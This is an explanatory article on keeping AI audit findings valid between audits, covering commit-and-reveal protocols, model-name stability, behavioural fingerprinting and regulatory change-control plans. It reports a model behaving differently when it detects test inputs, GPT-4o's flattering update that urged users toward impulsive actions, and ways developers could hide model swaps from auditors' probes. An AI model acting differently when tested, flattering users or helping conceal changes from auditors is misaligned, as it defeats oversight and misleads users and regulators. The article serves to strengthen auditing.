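# Commitment devices in AI auditing: fixing the tests, the weights and the records

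## How a system can change after it passes an audit, and what a commitment does about it

In an AI audit, someone other than the system's maker tests the system, or checks the maker's claims about it, and reports to people who cannot look inside it, such as customers and regulators. For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should also see training processes and internal records. Many audits examine only how a system behaves on a set of test cases. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that the result then serves as evidence for up to a year.

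For example, a lender might train its own model to decide on loan applications. The model reads an applicant's income, debts, payment history and a short written statement of the loan's purpose, then returns a score. The lender approves everyone who scores 620 or more. Each March, an outside auditor runs 5,000 invented applications through the system and compares the refusal rates of men and women whose finances match. If the gap is two percentage points or less, the lender passes and keeps lending for another twelve months based on that result.

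Lenders will soon face a situation close to this example. Credit scoring counts as a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act from December 2027, according to *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) in the German trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin. In the United States, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, ties the frequency of a bank's model checks partly to how often and how much the model changes. But the guidance leaves out generative AI. It is also not enforceable, so a bank that retrains its model in April and waits until March for the next check breaks no rule in it.

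### Where audit drift comes from

The March result describes one system on one day. "Audit drift" here means any change between audits that makes the earlier audit's findings no longer true of the system in use. It is not an established term. The nearest existing ones, Facchini's "version drift" and "product drift", cover only changes that a provider makes to a model it hosts for others, sometimes without renaming it.

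Most drift is probably routine. The lender retrains on the spring's repayment data, or an engineer fixes a bug in the code that reads payslips, and nobody means to deceive anyone. The audit's findings can still become outdated, and Brundage and colleagues think its conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An update can, for example, change the gaps in error rates between demographic groups. To measure that change, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, run the updated model and the unchanged original on the same cases and subtract one gap from the other. This is difficult even with the original available. In their simulations, audits that reached more definite conclusions were not necessarily more reliable.

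The lender can also substitute a model deliberately, passing the audit with a careful one and then quietly serving a more profitable one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an insurance company that has passed an audit of its claims model and wants to keep the model secret. A customer whose claim is approved or denied cannot tell which model made the decision. A motive for switching models is plausible because fairness and accuracy can conflict, and the auditor may care about fairness while the company cares about accuracy.

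Drift can also come from changes to the test or the records while the system stays the same. An auditor who wants to keep the client might see a March gap of 2.6 points and then set the limit at three, or the lender might delete the log of a bad week in July. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to detect records that a company has withheld or manipulated, for instance by sampling its logs at random. They ask for this only at the highest levels of assurance, and they say the top two of their four levels are not yet feasible.

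The last source of change requires no change to the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or the records. A model's output depends on everything in its input, so if the auditor's 5,000 applications all have round incomes and statements in the same tidy prose, the model can respond to those features and treat test cases more evenly than real ones. Saying that a model "recognises" a test means only that it responds in this way, though a developer could also train it to do so on purpose. The risk is greatest where a language model reads free text, because free text has many more features that could distinguish test cases from real ones than the ten numerical inputs of a simple scorecard.

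### Binding oneself

In economics, a "commitment device" is an arrangement by which people restrict their own later choices. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Thomas Schelling recalls coming to the idea in graduate school that the side in a negotiation that has visibly given up its freedom to retreat can be the stronger one. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) covers personal commitments, such as a runner who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. It defines a commitment device as one that makes certain future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". Devices range from hard, where failure costs real money, to soft, where it brings only some embarrassment or guilt.

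Bryan and colleagues exclude devices that aim to influence other people, but those are mostly the ones that matter in auditing. The lender binds itself so that the auditor and the borrowers will believe it. Devices aimed only at oneself are still useful. An auditor who fixes the pass mark in February gains some protection against her own leniency in March. Their point about motive also applies to auditing. A lender that leaves its model alone because retraining is expensive has made no commitment, and it will retrain as soon as the price falls.

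A device can prevent a change or merely make it detectable, and the two are easy to confuse. Prevention is the "infinitely expensive" end of the spectrum, where the lender cannot swap the model, for example because the hardware will run only one program. Detection leaves the lender free to swap but gives others a way to find out. A lender that cares only about money will still swap whenever its gain G is greater than p × F, where p is the chance of discovery and F is the penalty. With a gain of €200,000 and a penalty of €1 million, a 5% chance of discovery gives an expected penalty of €50,000, which is too small to deter the lender, while a 50% chance gives €500,000, which is enough.

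Cryptography can raise p, but p is still zero if nobody ever checks. Cryptography can't raise F, which has to come from a contract, a regulator or angry customers. One way to supply a consequence is the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues propose. The certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration. If any of them changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change.

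### The cryptographic tools

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash. Two files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, already uses this method, checking the SHA-256 hash of every array of weights and inputs for its tabular models before each run.

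A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret file, so that its owner can reveal the file later but cannot swap it. In the standard form, given by Luck and colleagues, a procedure takes a message m (here, the file) and a random number ρ and returns the commitment, com = Commit(m; ρ). The commitment must be hiding, which means com leaks nothing about m, and binding, which means its owner cannot feasibly open the same com to two different messages. The usual way to build one is to hash the file together with the random number, which takes little computation.

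A digital signature shows who made a hash or commitment, which neither shows on its own. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given file, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the auditor signs the lender's commitment after a pass, the lender cannot later present another commitment as the approved one. The signature shows which key signed which file, but not whether the file's content is true.

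A lender can keep records that grow over time in a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If the lender later edits an entry from July, that entry's hash no longer matches the value stored in the next one, and anyone who recomputes the chain can see the mismatch. A lender that controls the whole log could rebuild every entry from July onwards, so it has to periodically deposit the latest hash with an outside party, which is called anchoring. Even then, the chain cannot show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it.

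A Merkle tree lets a lender commit to a large set of records with a single value. The lender hashes each of the year's million loan decisions, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, which it publishes. An applicant can then check whether the published value covers her refusal without seeing anyone else's record. She needs only her own record and about 20 other hashes, because a million items take about 20 rounds of pairing.

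Zero-knowledge proofs go further, since they let the lender prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about it. For example, the lender could prove that the model behind a published commitment keeps the refusal gap under two points on a given test. Luck and colleagues require that an honest proof of a true statement always succeeds, that a prover without the right secret data cannot succeed, and that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. These proofs take a lot of computation, which Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, name as the obstacle to using them on larger models.

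Attestation relies on trust in hardware instead of a mathematical proof. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The chip hashes the software inside the enclave and signs a statement containing the hash. A remote auditor can then compare that hash with the hash of the software she examined. She has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the lender has to run its model in the enclave, which takes extra computing power.

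### One commit-and-reveal exchange

The lender and the auditor can do most of this with only hashes and random numbers. The March audit would then run as follows.

1. The lender saves its final weights to a file, draws a long random number and hashes the two together. It publishes the hash, with the date, and keeps the file and the number to itself.
2. The auditor writes a test file with the 5,000 applications, the formula for the refusal gap and the pass mark of two points. She adds a random number of her own, hashes the lot and publishes that hash.
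3. Once both hashes are public, and not before, the auditor gives the lender her test file and her random number. The lender hashes them and compares the result with the hash she published.
4. The lender shows the auditor its weights file and its random number, perhaps on its own premises under a confidentiality agreement. She hashes them and compares the result with the lender's published hash.
5. The auditor runs the test on that file and publishes the gap next to the pass mark.

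Suppose the lender sees the test in step 3 and spends the weekend retraining on those 5,000 applications. The new weights have a new hash, so step 4 fails. Luck and colleagues showed why the weights must be fixed before the lender sees the test. They built a model that scored over 99% on an audit set its developer had seen in advance and under 30% on fresh cases. If the auditor instead drops 300 applications on which an early trial went badly, step 3 fails. In July the auditor can return unannounced, ask for the file that is scoring applications that morning, and hash it with the lender's random number from March. A match means the weights are the same, provided the file she receives is the one in use, which is a separate problem.

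Hashing cannot close every loophole. An auditor could publish commitments to ten different tests and open only the one that the lender passes. The parties therefore need a dated public list with one commitment per side per audit. Either party could also refuse to open its commitment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. The same rule would work here if an unopened commitment counted as a fail.

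The random numbers protect content that someone could guess. A file of billions of unpublished weights hardly needs one, because nobody could guess the file, but a pass mark does. Suppose the auditor wants to keep the pass mark secret until step 3 and publishes a plain hash of it. The lender knows that the mark is probably between 0.1 and 10.0 points, in steps of a tenth, which leaves 100 candidates. The lender can hash all of them in well under a second and find the one that matches. If the auditor first attaches a random 256-bit number to the pass mark, the lender has to guess that number too, and there are about 10 to the power 77 possibilities. She reveals the number together with the pass mark, so checking is as easy as before.

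Weights can be guessable too. If the lender uses a model that anyone can download, a stranger can hash the public file and see that it matches the commitment. Loan decisions are even easier to guess because each is either an approval or a refusal, so every record in the Merkle tree needs its own random number.

### Four devices against drift

Auditors and developers can use these tools, or plain rules and contracts, to build four devices.

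| Device | What it fixes | Source of drift it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | The test cases, the measure and the pass mark | Tests altered after the fact |
| Weights frozen between audits | The model file | Routine updates; substitution too, if someone checks the file in use |
| Hash-chained logs | The record of what the system did | Records altered after the fact |
| Signed snapshots of a model's history | Which saved version came from where, and who vouches for it | Substitution and undeclared updates |

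The devices mostly come from separate fields. Medicine and psychology register tests before seeing the results, computer security uses hash chains, and software distribution uses signed records of origin. AI auditing already uses some of these devices. *Same Model, Different People* fixed the records, the reference and the analysis for its second language model before scoring any of the records.

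No row of the table deals with a model that responds differently when it detects a test. A hash cannot reveal this behaviour, because the file is the same in the test and in use. Freezing the weights and fixing the test in advance do together at least allow an experiment, in which the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in one sign of a test. If the scores differ consistently over repeated runs, a change of weights cannot be the reason.

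A system's behavior can also change while its weights stay frozen. In May the lender could change only its cutoff, raising it from 620 to 640. The hash of the weights would still match at every inspection, but the refusal gap might differ from the one the auditor measured in March. Reuel and colleagues point out that products such as ChatGPT combine several models with filters on inputs and outputs, and that these parts change over the product's life. A commitment meant to keep the March findings true has to cover the whole serving configuration, meaning everything that shapes the system's answers, including the cutoff, the filters and the software around the model.

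## Model names that stay the same while the system changes

The lender in the running example trains its own model, so it has a file that someone can hash. Many companies have no such file because they rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google, sending it text over the internet and getting text back. They often know only the system's name.

Suppose the lender now rents a language model called "reader-2" to score the written statements on its loan applications. The auditor tests reader-2 in March and certifies that it treats men and women alike. In July the lender is still sending statements to reader-2. The certificate applies only if that name still refers to the system the auditor tested, and neither she nor the lender can check whether it does.

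### Referential stability

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call the step from a name to the system behind it a "resolution". On any one occasion, reader-2 resolves to a single configuration of weights, filters, software, hardware and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A name can also resolve to nothing, for example after the developer retires the model.

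A name has referential stability if it refers to the same configuration on every occasion that matters. Someone has to specify those occasions, which could be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination. The name reader-2 might be stable for an afternoon but not for a year, or stable within France but not across France and Germany because German customers get an extra filter. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, has names with different degrees of stability. A branch name moves to each new commit, or saved version, on that branch. A tag is supposed to stay on one commit, but people can move it. A commit hash always refers to the same commit because Git computes it from the content.

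A safety claim is "bound" if the model's name refers to the same system on every occasion when people mean to rely on the claim. By issuing a certificate, the auditor asserts both that some system passed her test in March and that people who use reader-2 in July reach that same system. If the developer replaces the weights in May, the first assertion stays true but the certificate becomes unbound. The new model may be just as fair as the old one, but the auditor has no grounds for saying so, and she won't know this if the developer doesn't announce the replacement. She can either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every July score as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Ristea and Mavroudis consider both options burdensome.

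Stability is a separate matter from safety, since a name can lead to the same terrible model for years.

### OpenAI's own identifier

OpenAI's older interface for developers returns a short code, `system_fingerprint`, with each answer. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the code as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. According to that description, the code changes when the customer alters the request settings or when OpenAI updates its infrastructure, which "may happen a few times a year". An auditor might therefore be able to detect a change in the system by comparing the code returned in March with the one returned in July.

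Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether this would work. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent requests to six OpenAI model names in rounds of 100, all from the same American account. They kept the prompt, random seed and every other setting fixed, and used a temperature of zero to minimize randomness in the choice of words. This gave 69,600 observations, or 11,600 per name. Four of the six names include a date, which marks them as "pinned" versions that are never supposed to change.

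| Model name | Pinned? | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | No | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Yes | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | No | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Yes | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Yes | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Yes | 77 | 14.8% |

An auditor who recorded a code in March would have been very unlikely to see it again on her next request, even if she used a pinned model name. OpenAI now lists the field containing this code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

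This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights of any pinned model. The code reflects both weights and infrastructure, so a new value may mean only that a different machine or software version handled the request. The 223 codes also don't amount to 223 changes, because a large service runs many machines at once and a request can land on any of them. Ristea and Mavroudis compared the codes, not the answers that came with them. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and the codes alone can't show whether that happened. The study shows that auditors can't use the field as a reference, but it leaves open whether the pinned models behaved differently in any way that would matter to an auditor.

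The codes seem to carry some information about the model. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documented practice of sending requests for the undated name to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared no codes with any other name. But outsiders have no key for working out the weights, software or hardware from a code.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found that a hosted model's answers changed while every recorded field stayed constant. They wanted to use the model to judge solutions to arithmetic tasks, and decided in advance that identical requests a day apart had to reach an agreement of 0.99, but the result was 0.78. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so the day's gap explained almost none of the disagreement. `system_fingerprint` did not predict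 which answers would be stable. Heavy traffic raised the disagreement 8.4-fold even on a server that Zhu and Zhang ran themselves, with software designed to prevent such variation.

An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently, usually because servers process requests in batches and the size of the batch slightly affects how the arithmetic rounds. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding determines which one the model outputs. An auditor who compares one answer from March with one from July may therefore find a difference even if nobody has changed the model.

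### GPT-4o's flattering update

Ristea and Mavroudis use two incidents to show what happens in practice when a model's name stays the same while the system changes. The first concerns GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

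Within a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred in turn to the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and the old version again. OpenAI had not announced the new version because it expected the effect to be subtle. By its own count, it had released five major updates under that name since May 2024.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that anyone who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update had no way to tell if the results still held. Elsewhere they write that the update made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. That goes too far, because those evaluations were still true of the version they had tested and became relevant again once OpenAI restored it. Neither description covers the dated versions that OpenAI sells to developers. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT and does not mention them. A researcher who had tested a dated version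 may have had a system that stayed the same throughout, though not the one that ChatGPT's users were talking to.

Rerunning an old audit might not have caught the problem either. The results of OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

### Grok's images

The second incident concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. The state of Virginia says in a lawsuit that xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Users were soon making sexualised pictures of real people, some of whom appeared to be children.

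The system then changed more than once under the same name. The company first limited image generation and editing to paying users. On 14 January 2026, DW reported, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it was blocking certain images by location. Grok's behavior then depended partly on where the user was, so auditors could no longer assume that a finding from one country held in another.

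Regulators had to deal with a system that kept changing. The European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, the D.C. Attorney General's Office wrote that American attorneys general wanted assurances that the new safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", and a test on a single day can't establish durability.

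Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the audit trail was "effectively broken" because nobody could isolate the version that produced the images from the version meant to fix them, but the evidence supports a weaker claim.

The European Commission opened an inquiry despite uncertainty about the version of Grok involved. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. The Commission can answer much of that without identifying a version, and the documents it ordered X to keep may let it reconstruct the sequence of versions.

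Another difficulty was deciding what counted as Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that the company offers Grok in three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned it. Virginia alleges that after X announced its fix, users could still make such images through a separate app and website. A regulator who checked only the Grok account on X would have missed them. The Commission's inquiry was still open in early December 2026.

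### Fingerprinting a model by its behaviour

An outsider can also ignore the developer's labels and compare how the system behaves on two dates. Because single answers vary, they have to compare a collection of answers from each date. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this.

1. They put a fixed set of prompts to the model many times, 800 short requests in all. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together. This is the baseline fingerprint.
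2. A few hours later they repeat the same requests.
3. For each prompt they take twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one, then subtract the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. If nothing has changed, the result should be near zero. They add up the results for all prompts.
4. They shuffle the old and new answers together, deal them into two random piles and recompute the total, many times over. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 give a total as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.
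5. They accumulate this evidence over successive rounds. Once it passes a threshold, they record a change and take a new baseline.

The third and fourth steps allow for noise, so a model whose answers vary widely, but in the same way in March and July, triggers no alarm.

In tests on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the model version, the serving software and the numerical precision of the weights. Each change showed up in the next fingerprint. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Outside these tests, an alarm in December 2025 led the hosting company Parasail to confirm that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm had detected a real change, but it was not evidence that the weights were new. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every round set off an alarm, which makes it hard to say what would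 count as a change there.

Other methods cost far less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). For GPT-4.1, these values fluctuated around a steady average over two weeks in August 2025. By comparing averages, the method can detect a single step of further training, and a year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, return these probabilities.

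*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by d, the odds between them are e^(d/T) to 1, where T is the temperature. When the scores are tied, each token comes up half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights moves the scores apart by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds become 1.05 to 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, they become about 148 to 1, so one of the two tokens practically disappears and a handful of requests is enough to detect the change.

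They used this method to follow 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who missed the entry could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

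Ristea and Mavroudis doubt that existing methods can handle as much variation as they saw in OpenAI's codes. But they did not test any of those methods, and the 45 services without a lasting change suggest that the noise is often manageable.

### Accidental and concealed changes

Behavioural fingerprinting works best when nobody is trying to defeat it. Further training usually alters weights throughout a model, which changes its answers even to prompts unrelated to the training, so an auditor can use almost any prompt to detect it. Changes outside the weights can be narrower. For example, a new filter on requests to edit photographs would not change the model's answer to the prompt "x", so the auditor also needs prompts close to whatever she certified.

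A developer can hide a change by tuning the new system until its answers to the auditor's prompts match the old ones. It first has to identify those prompts, but the same letter sent as a prompt every hour from the same account is easy to spot. Sending more requests doesn't help the auditor, because the developer can match those answers too.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest spreading the auditor's requests over many accounts and locations so that they blend into ordinary traffic. They also suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can rerun, and a private set, which the auditor changes over time. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the developer has probably adapted to the public set.

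The private set is hard to keep private, though. To compare July with March, the auditor must have already sent the same prompts to the developer's servers in March. The prompts stay secret only as long as the developer cannot tell them apart from other customers' requests. Ristea and Mavroudis turn instead to attestation for proof that holds even when the developer has a motive to conceal a change, but attestation requires the developer's cooperation.

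## Freezing a model between reviews

Someone who can't reliably detect changes to a model may prefer a promise that it won't change. A weight freeze is a rule or mechanism that keeps a model's weights the same between audits. A lender whose model passes an audit in March would then keep the same weights until the following March, regardless of the repayment data it collects in the spring.

A lender can rarely freeze its whole system for a year. If a regulator reinterprets a lending rule in June, the lender has to apply the new reading long before the next audit. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes that lenders using language models keep the weights fixed but allow changes to the instructions and software around them, provided that each change first passes a recorded test.

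### Fixed weights and editable instructions

In Akhtyamov's design, several language-model agents share the work on a credit application. One deals with the client, another underwrites the loan, and others handle compliance and legal questions. Each agent works through small named units for tasks such as verifying a company's registration or checking who ultimately owns it. Each unit has its own instruction text, rules for calling other software, and answer format. An agent's "harness" is the set of units available to it and their settings.

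The system can rewrite instructions, change how it calls other software and swap one unit for another. It can't fine-tune the model (train it further), and it pins the model by its digest, or hash. This rule would forbid the lender's April retraining but allow a new sentence in the instructions.

Akhtyamov draws the line there because supervisors need changes they can review. They expect each change to come with a cause, a test result, a person who approved it and a way to undo it. A reviewer can compare two versions of an instruction and see that a threshold went from 25% to 40%, but two versions of a weights file may differ in billions of numbers, and nobody can turn that difference into a list of named changes.

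The argument is right about readability but overstates the rest. A retraining also has a date, a reason and a test result, and the lender can undo it by loading the old file. Even a readable edit can mislead reviewers, because one new sentence in a language model's instructions may change its answers to cases the sentence doesn't mention. Reviewers therefore need a test of every edit as well as its text. Akhtyamov calls this test the admission gate.

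### The admission gate

Akhtyamov tried the gate on a simulated queue of compliance alerts. An alert arises when the name of a company's owner matches, for example, a name on a sanctions list, on a list of politicians or in a hostile news report. The system must either flag the case or clear it. At first, it must flag every case where the match is of a relevant type and the owner holds at least 25% of the first firm in the ownership chain. Then the regulator reinterprets the rule, and the old harness starts flagging too many cases.

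1. Compliance staff write the new rule as a short program, which relabels a store of past cases. The gate uses half of these cases, and the other half serves only to check the gate's decisions.
2. New cases arrive in windows of 500. The system groups the errors that analysts have found, takes up to three of the commonest kinds and tries up to three small edits for each, such as a higher threshold.
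3. The gate runs the current harness and the edited one on the same past cases. Among the n cases where the error in question is possible, it counts those that the edit corrects (b) and those that it spoils (c). The improvement is g = (b − c)/n.
4. To allow for luck, the gate subtracts a margin of 1.96 × √((b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³) from g. The result must be above zero.
5. The gate then takes all the past cases that the current harness gets right. The edit may turn at most 0.5% of them wrong.
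6. The gate writes the outcome to a hash-chained log, with the hashes of both versions, before any successful edit goes into service.

If no edit for one kind of error succeeds in three windows in a row, the system tries to replace the whole unit with another from a fixed library. The replacement has to pass the same gate.

In one run, the regulator changed how to measure an owner's stake. The new rule multiplies the stakes along the chain, so a person who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the applicant has a stake of 24% and falls below the threshold. The system's first edit stopped treating formal designations, the most serious type of match, as relevant. Among 4,561 harmless cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. The net improvement of 6.2 percentage points exceeded the margin of 0.7, so the edit passed step 4. But it also cleared designated owners whom the rule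 still covered, which made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong, far more than the 33 allowed in step 5.

After 21 failed edits and four failed replacements, the system tried a unit that multiplies the stakes and compares the result with the correct threshold. False alarms fell by 26.3 points and only 21 previously correct answers became wrong, so the unit passed the gate.

Akhtyamov ran 90 such simulations, covering three kinds of rule change at three levels of severity. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on the cases held aside. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit that reduced the errors analysts could see in the current window. The system then admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. For rule changes of medium severity, the table gives the share of harmless cases flagged and the share of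 risky cases missed.

| Change in the rule | No adaptation | Simple check | Admission gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| News reports no longer count alone | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
| Stakes multiplied along the chain | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% | 2.0% / 1.9% |

Analysts in the simulation review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they see all the false alarms and hardly any of the misses. The easiest way to reduce visible errors is therefore to stop flagging cases. A lender that looked only at its false alarms would have thought the simple check worked perfectly.

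The gate depends on correct labels for the past cases. When Akhtyamov left them labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. The 0.5% limit can also be too strict. After the most severe change in how to measure stakes, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs because random noise alone pushed the repair over the limit. With a 1% limit, the repair passed every time.

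### How much the trial shows

The simulations used no language model. A fixed rule with 2% random error stood in for the agent, a random search proposed the edits, and the library already contained the right replacement. The simulations therefore did not test the pinning of weights, although it was part of the design. Akhtyamov also calls the finding of no harmful admissions a weak test, because the held-out cases came from the same stream as the ones the gate used. The comparison with the simple check is more informative, although the size of the difference depends on how few misses analysts are assumed to see.

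The gate can protect only what it measures, and the simulated cases contained no data on sex or ethnicity. Suppose the lender ran the gate on its 5,000 test applications, half of them from women, and the current system decided 4,800 correctly. An edit could make 24 of those decisions wrong. If all 24 were wrongful refusals of women, the refusal gap would grow by 24/2,500, or about one percentage point, which is half of what the auditor allows. The gate compares each edit with the previous version, so a second edit could add another point. The auditor could prevent this by adding the refusal gap to the gate's conditions and always measuring it against the March version.

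Akhtyamov also admits that pinning "binds our changes and not the provider's". A lender that rents reader-2 can promise not to fine-tune it, but the developer can still change it. For hosted models, Akhtyamov recommends fixed model versions and settings, stored responses from other software, and regular test prompts. These would help the lender notice a change but wouldn't prevent one. A lender that holds the weights itself can promise to keep them unchanged, but outsiders still need separate proof that it did.

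### Changes planned in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the AI devices it had allowed onto the market typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and don't change with use. Locking made a device easy to review but hard to improve because, without some other arrangement, a manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again to make a significant change.

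The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without a new application.

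One early example is Caption Guidance, software from Caption Health that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the company's application included a plan for future modifications. A plan for such software might allow the maker to retrain the model on images from new scanners. It could specify how many test images to use, require the new version to do at least as well as the old one on each type of scanner, and explain what could happen to patients if the tests missed a fault.

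A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, so a significant one needs a new application. For example, a plan for retraining the ultrasound software on new scanners would not cover extending it to diagnose heart disease. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA explains when a modification still requires a new submission, and provides a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

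Unlike Akhtyamov's rule, such a plan can permit new weights. The manufacturer commits to a procedure for changing the model, and the approval covers versions that don't exist yet. This works only if the tests in the plan are good enough to catch a bad version, because the FDA won't review each one before it is used on patients.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance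 and described in the technical documentation.

Suppose the lender's documentation provides for retraining the model every April and then testing the refusal gap. That retraining needs no new assessment. Suppose the lender then raises its cutoff from 620 to 640 in May, which the documentation doesn't mention. This change needs a new assessment only if it affects compliance, for example by widening the gap.

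The lender initially decides this for itself. For credit scoring, the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment internally, whereas the FDA reads and authorises a manufacturer's plan. A lender could therefore write a very broad plan without needing outside approval beforehand. The Commission may narrow this freedom. CERRE's policy report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification.

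Akhtyamov suggests writing the admission gate into the technical documentation, so that every edit it admits counts as determined in advance. This approach seems plausible for the simulated system, where the only possible edits were changes to a few thresholds and match types. It is less clear that it would work for a language model that writes its own instructions, since nobody can list all the sentences it might produce. The documentation could still specify the test in advance, but a regulator would have to accept the test in place of a description of the changes. No supervisor had reviewed the proposal.

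The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* also describes an exemption for systems already on the market, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The law firm notes that the cut-off for being on the market was still 2 August 2026, although the rules start later. A lender with an old enough system can avoid the high-risk duties by leaving its design alone. This gives the lender a strong incentive to freeze the system, even if it has never been properly assessed, and to put off any repair big enough to end the exemption.

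### General-purpose models that change between assessments

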